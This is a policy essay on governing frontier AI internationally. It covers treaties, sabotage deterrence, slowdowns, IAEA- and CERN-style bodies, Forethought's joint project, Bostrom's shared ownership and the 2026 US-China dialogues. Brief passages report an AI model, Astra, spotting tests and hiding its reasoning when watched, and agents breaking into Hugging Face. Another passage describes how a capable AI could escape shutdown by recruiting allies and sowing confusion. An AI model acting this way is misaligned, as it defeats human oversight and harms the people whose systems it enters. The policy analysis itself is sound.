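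Destroying the chips would extend the warning to a decade or more, because the country would have to rebuild an industry. Scher and colleagues reject this option because it would give up the benefits of existing AI. They mention alternatives, such as switches that let America and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. These would probably deter a breakout better than inspections, but they would also give each country a weapon against the other's economy.

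### The power of the enforcer

The treaty would let two governments decide what everyone else may compute, and neither has an obvious reason to give up that power. A government could also use the monitoring of researchers to watch its critics. Scher and colleagues accept these risks but argue that the current path is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

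That reply is strongest while the ban lasts. The council would guard a technology that nobody has, and on paper, at least, neither member could use the machinery alone. The danger would grow when the ban ended. Under the proposal, a "globally-monitored AI development project" might be one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and the same two governments would presumably run it.

The treaty has no end date. Other possible conditions for lifting the ban include a record of years of successful alignment work, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse and theft. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. The conditions have no numerical thresholds and their details are unsettled, so a member could always say they hadn't been met.

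It would also be hard to establish that a record of success was genuine. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that outside testers found Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If good behaviour in tests is such weak evidence, scientists would need methods that don't yet exist before they could recommend lifting the ban.

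### Sabotage without a treaty

The best-known alternative to a treaty is deterrence through the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI, so the expectation of sabotage would deter states from seeking one. A threatened state might begin by spying and secretly interfering with training, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself.

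This approach has the advantage that states don't have to trust each other or admit foreign inspectors. MIRI's draft ultimately depends on the same threat. But a treaty defines a violation in advance, whereas under pure deterrence each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore weaker than it sounds. A missile attack is unmistakable, and the victim strikes back afterwards. To stop a superintelligence project, a state would have to strike first, at research that might look from outside like the work of any other busy data centre. In July, OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would normally see less than the developer does. A state cannot deter a project it fails to detect, and a false alarm could start a war. The developer could also keep copies of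 its weights elsewhere, in which case an attack would delay the project by only months and leave the attacker with a furious opponent.

Deterrence by sabotage also requires governments to have access to one another's laboratories. Thieves can enter a laboratory that saboteurs can enter, and Paul Christiano's plan for slowing down AI development begins with keeping thieves out.

### Slow enough to stop

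In his November lectures, Christiano said the slowdown he wants would give developers time to build the security, governance and risk management they would need to be able to stop later. The third lecture covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Unlike a ban, a slowdown would allow development to continue at a pace that people could still control.

In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he proposed a more specific first step, which is for developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. If a company built a dangerous system and delayed releasing it, someone might steal the system or the techniques behind it. The company would then be competing with the thief, and waiting would become too risky. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees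 about theft but thinks that people worry far too much about rivals catching up without it during a pause.

Christiano's urgency comes from the speed of recent AI progress. He thinks there is roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and about 40% now. He also said the latest findings from Anthropic and METR were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over six to 12 months. This would be an important change, because Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling. Three METR researchers had spent weeks examining Anthropic's private data, but they couldn't publish it.

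BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes the board member as seeing "really no evidence" of a natural slowdown in the next four years. His risk figures are imprecise, and he describes them as subjective. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%. In November he said it was closer to 10% than to 1%, which may not be a change.

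Christiano thinks it would be much harder than it sounds to carry on developing AI and shut the systems down if they become dangerous, because a capable AI could recruit human allies and set governments, companies and the public against one another. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he points out that people in the street wouldn't know whether the AI had caused a crisis or a government was abusing its power.

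Controlling the pace of development also requires a way to measure progress. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The great advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that it would capture improvements from better algorithms. But developers can't tell in advance which abilities will appear at a given score, and the score doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning or from spending more computation on each answer. Developers would also calculate the score themselves, so outsiders would need access to the model to check it.

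An agreement between states to slow AI development would be even harder to verify than a ban. Under a ban, a hidden cluster of 50,000 chips would be evidence of cheating. If research continued, inspectors would have to judge whether permitted work was going too fast, and pausing algorithmic progress would require much the same scrutiny of researchers as MIRI's treaty. However, governments and companies would give up much less under a slowdown. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, doubts that a complete and indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable, but thinks one extra year would be very valuable if it came just as AI began to improve its own algorithms.

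Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, wants the United States to regulate itself first and then invite China to do the same. He told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. MIRI's estimate that China would catch up in six months doesn't contradict him, because a follower can close a gap by copying and then slow down when there is less left to copy. The disagreement is over whether a Chinese company would overtake an American one that paused, and the evidence so far shows only that Chinese models have trailed.

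### Support for prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. In a poll the institute published around the same time, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

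The institute had a stake in that result, but an independent poll a year later found similar unease. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. A majority of each party's supporters said "too fast".

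Neither poll shows support for MIRI's treaty. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, and neither question mentioned Chinese inspectors in American data centres or air strikes on countries that refuse to join. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the present ones, but support might still fall if people mistakenly thought that a ban would take those away.

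Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and suggest working toward the treaty in stages. The first stage would consist of public declarations, early talks and limited sharing of information about chips. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September would fit in this stage. Advance notice of large training runs would come in the second stage, and negotiations on a cap only in the third.

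## An international agency or a single joint laboratory

MIRI's treaty would stop frontier development altogether. In the week of 13 October 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race might end if development continues, according to The Information, which cited people who knew about the talk.

In the outcome Sam Altman seemed to favour, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would audit the most powerful AI systems before release and track how much computing power developers used. Under what he called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge or work under one organisation, like the European physics laboratory CERN, and supply models to its member countries. Under the "Eliezer plan", one developer's self-improving AI would make that developer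 so powerful that it could "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying of that outcome, "Obviously I think that one's terrible."

The name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who in 2022 gave burning every GPU in the world as an example of the drastic step a careful developer might need to take before a careless one built something lethal. The melting needn't be literal. According to Inc. Russia, the winning company might stop sharing computing power with others or, in the extreme case, shut down their computing power. In either case, Cotra's runaway company would be using its lead against its competitors.

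Altman also complained that hardly anyone had proposed a workable limit on the speed of AI development, and said that OpenAI couldn't risk losing ground to its rivals in the meantime. Infobae reports that OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support.

### What nuclear inspectors can do

The IAEA gets its access through agreements with governments. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check. Each government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the operators' records with what they find. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a first bomb would take. They aim to detect the loss within a month if the material could go straight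 into a weapon, and within a year if it would need enrichment first.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a secret programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb, partly at a site they had inspected regularly. The International Atomic Energy Agency then wrote an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to test for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary. Most countries have accepted it, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

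The International Atomic Energy Agency can't force its way into a nuclear site. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. That delay of more than four years is longer than the time between the launch of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

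Altman's proposed agency would need more power than the IAEA, which leaves reactor licensing to national regulators and whose safety standards are mostly advisory. An agency that audited models before release would be doing a national regulator's work in every country. The agency could also miss models that developers never release, unless its tracking of computing power led inspectors to them.

The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is weakest on whom the inspectors visit. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, open only civilian facilities of their own choosing. An exact copy for AI would exempt the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the most capable models. To make a difference, an agency would have to start with those two countries. OpenAI first proposed an international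 agency for AI in May 2023, and neither government has publicly offered to let one into its companies' laboratories.

### The plan to own the dangerous parts

In 1946 the United States proposed going much further than inspecting national nuclear plants. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors couldn't police such plants for long, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. It recommended that an international authority own the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license countries to carry out only the safe ones. Inspectors would no longer have to guess what a government meant to do with an enrichment plant, because having one would itself be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear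 warning and still have plants on their own territory.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in the last stage, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs within three months and agree on controls afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto.

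The Soviet Union had reason to object to the plan, which would have sent foreign inspectors across its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would also have kept the knowledge of how to make them. President Truman told Baruch that the United States shouldn't give up its weapons until it was sure that nobody else could arm. In July 1946 the United States exploded two bombs in tests in the Pacific. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

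Countries setting up a joint owner of advanced AI would have the same argument about who gives up what first. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to hand over a finished weapon while the other was still building one. That makes one part of the negotiation easier, but only until one side pulls ahead.

### Who would own and run a joint laboratory

CERN is an odd model for a joint AI laboratory. Its member states each have one vote and pay according to their national income, and its founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory building superintelligence would have to keep its results secret, and armies would be interested in them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that espionage hardly matters in fundamental physics but could be critical in an AI laboratory, whose staff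 would come from all over the world and might have diplomatic protection. CERN also costs well under $2 billion a year, while Forethought expects the largest AI training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

The most detailed design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which describes its specifics as almost certainly wrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project is modeled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network starting in the 1960s and allocated votes largely according to investment.

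The project would own the models and other intellectual property, and would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the work. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

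The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries "in good standing" 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members, including companies. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the rules it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

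But companies' shares carry no votes, so the United States' share of the votes would depend on who bought the 23%. If countries bought all of it and the shares reserved for countries in good standing didn't vote, 90% of the shares would vote and the United States would have 58% of the votes. If companies bought 12 of those 23 percentage points, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes and could pass major decisions by itself. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree would prevent this, but it appears only in the description of the plan. The draft treaty in the appendix requires two-thirds of the votes but not the founders' agreement.

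Member states would get a share of the profits, a say in decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would be in good standing and would get cheap, restricted access to models, 10% of the profits between them, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would divide half of that 10% equally among countries and half by population. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the total. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy one.

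### How it would end the race

Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to show that the model wasn't gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The hypothetical run described at the start, which used 100,000 chips for 90 days, would fall just under it.

The project would also spend more than anyone else, on training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead to stop for a few months during an intelligence explosion without losing its lead. The larger runs would bring AGI sooner, and Forethought accepts that in order to have someone who can choose when to stop. But building this lead would be a mistake if the members then disagreed about whether to stop.

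Countries outside the project would lose all AI-related trade if they raced, a threat that is strong against most of them but weak against China. China could buy shares, but the project is designed to be mostly American. The precedent of Intelsat is discouraging, because the Soviet Union responded to it with a rival system, Intersputnik. Bostrom adds that a joint laboratory would not stop competitors merely by existing. All capable countries would also have to agree to give up their own projects, and an agreement that strong might make the laboratory unnecessary.

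The United States would also have to want this. Forethought suggests the other founders bargain as a group, offering money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. If those weren't enough, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Forethought concedes many of these threats seem unlikely today and expects them to become believable only once governments think AGI is close.

### One laboratory, one centre of power

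Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Someone has to decide what the AI should do when its written rules are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AI then quickly improved itself to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own AI. They would get their power back only if the board chose to return it. This scenario assumes an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one place, which Forethought says nobody can rule out.

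A private company is the least likely to dominate everyone else, because its government starts out much stronger and can take it over. A single government's project would face other governments that could threaten war or cut off its chip supplies. A consortium would have more military and economic strength than any one country, and would include the chip suppliers. A joint laboratory therefore makes it easier for all the members together to dominate everyone else, though it makes it harder for one member to seize control.

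The protection against a single member is also weaker than it looks. The listed major decisions don't include starting a training run or using a model for the project's own research. The United States could presumably make both decisions by simple majority, within a safety policy approved by a two-thirds vote. Yet Cotra's argument is about internal use, and the accidents of 2026 happened during tests and training.

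The real checks on the project would be physical. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, the leader of each founding country would have access to switches that disable the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights. The switches would need careful rules, because if one government could use them alone, even New Zealand could stop the whole project. Bostrom describes a system that avoids this, in which each country regularly sends a coded message and the data centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If nine countries had keys and the centres needed four messages, it would take six countries withholding their messages to stop the project.

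Splitting the weights protects stored copies, but a model has to be decrypted to run, so a government that seized a working data centre might find a usable copy unless the chips kept it locked. Soldiers could also remove the switches if they had time. All the protections therefore depend on the other founders noticing a seizure quickly.

With a single laboratory, members would also lose the safeguard of buying AI from several developers, whose models could check one another for secret loyalties. If a few engineers or officials corrupted the joint model, every member would be using it.

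Forethought proposes a temporary arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also began with interim terms, and the American share of control shrank over time. But if research sped up tenfold, five years would bring as much progress as fifty years at the present pace. If the interim rules failed, the members would have very unequal power by the time they negotiated the permanent terms.

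### Oversight by elected governments

Dario Amodei prefers joint oversight by elected governments. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI by controlling the chip supply, then offer the benefits to countries that cooperated. His three steps of September 2026 follow the same order. The companies would remain separate, and the governments would supervise them without owning the models.

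Forethought gives two reasons to trust several democracies more than one. Each government would insist on checks because it feared the others, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a majority of them is unlikely to want dictatorship. It also argues that including every country would add little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This arithmetic counts people as represented whenever their government has a vote, which probably overstates how well governments represent their people. The billions left out would also depend heavily on the coalition keeping its promises to them.

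The events of June 2026 suggest that sharing control would be difficult even among allies. The American order on Fable and Mythos also applied to allies, who had no vote on it. A coalition would need the United States to accept that its partners could sometimes say no.

### Private companies with owners everywhere

Bostrom thinks that new international bodies would take too long to build and that private companies with owners all over the world should develop AGI instead. In his most detailed example, a single American "AGI Corp" sells shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China, with a cap of perhaps 20% for any one country. The United States could still regulate the company or order it to stop, but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom doesn't say whether one company would be better than several.

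He hopes shared ownership would reduce the temptation to race or sabotage. A rival government that would profit from AGI Corp's success would have less to gain from bombing its data centres, and rich and powerful Americans with shares would resist a government takeover. Shared ownership would also rely on property law, which already works, rather than on an untested treaty organisation. His other main argument is that a nationalised American project would be unfair because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity.

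He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, 4.2% of the world's people, shared a nationalised project equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that ownership of the world's stocks is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

That comparison covers only money, and control could be much more concentrated. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the last might go to the founders. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the founders' ten shares would carry about 85% of the votes. A country holding 200 shares of the first class, a fifth of the company, would have less than 2%. Bostrom says the votes per share are only illustrative and that control should ideally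 be spread widely too. But Anthropic's founders have arranged to keep a majority of the votes on most matters after its listing, and founders of other companies would probably want the same.

The model also depends on the American government keeping its promises. A foreign investor in Anthropic last June would have owned part of a company whose product the government forbade foreigners to use. Bostrom expects Washington to restrict sales of powerful AI for military reasons, and expects rivals such as China to keep their own projects as a result. He answers that an American government project would give them even more reason to do so. He also admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence unless charities or governments bought shares for them.

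Bostrom describes his proposal as "basically the status quo" and doesn't hold it with great conviction. It is most convincing as an argument against nationalisation, because the company and the government could each refuse the other. It does little about the danger Cotra describes, since a few founders with most of the votes could still keep their best system to themselves. The proposal could operate alongside an inspecting agency, but without one, outsiders would have to rely on the American government to notice if they did.

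### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States, whose consent an agency would need, have begun to talk. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal both governments can share without giving anything up.

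In late September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing "respects" the American wording, which stops short of adopting it. Neither text mentions inspections, limits on training or a joint laboratory.

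Bessent was more specific on the American side in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be useful even if the countries didn't trust each other, because a better test for hacking ability helps a government examine its own companies' models.

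Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The second commitment is narrower, because a general who approves a campaign satisfies it even if drones then choose every target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement wasn't in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi urged cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

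Trump told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). At the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to include an international agency. Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead and that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

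The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably trigger its use (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to be used only for more serious incidents, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders told quickly about anything involving the control of nuclear weapons.

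How quickly a warning goes out depends on the company that discovers the accident, and OpenAI took a week in July. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is still building its reporting system. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.
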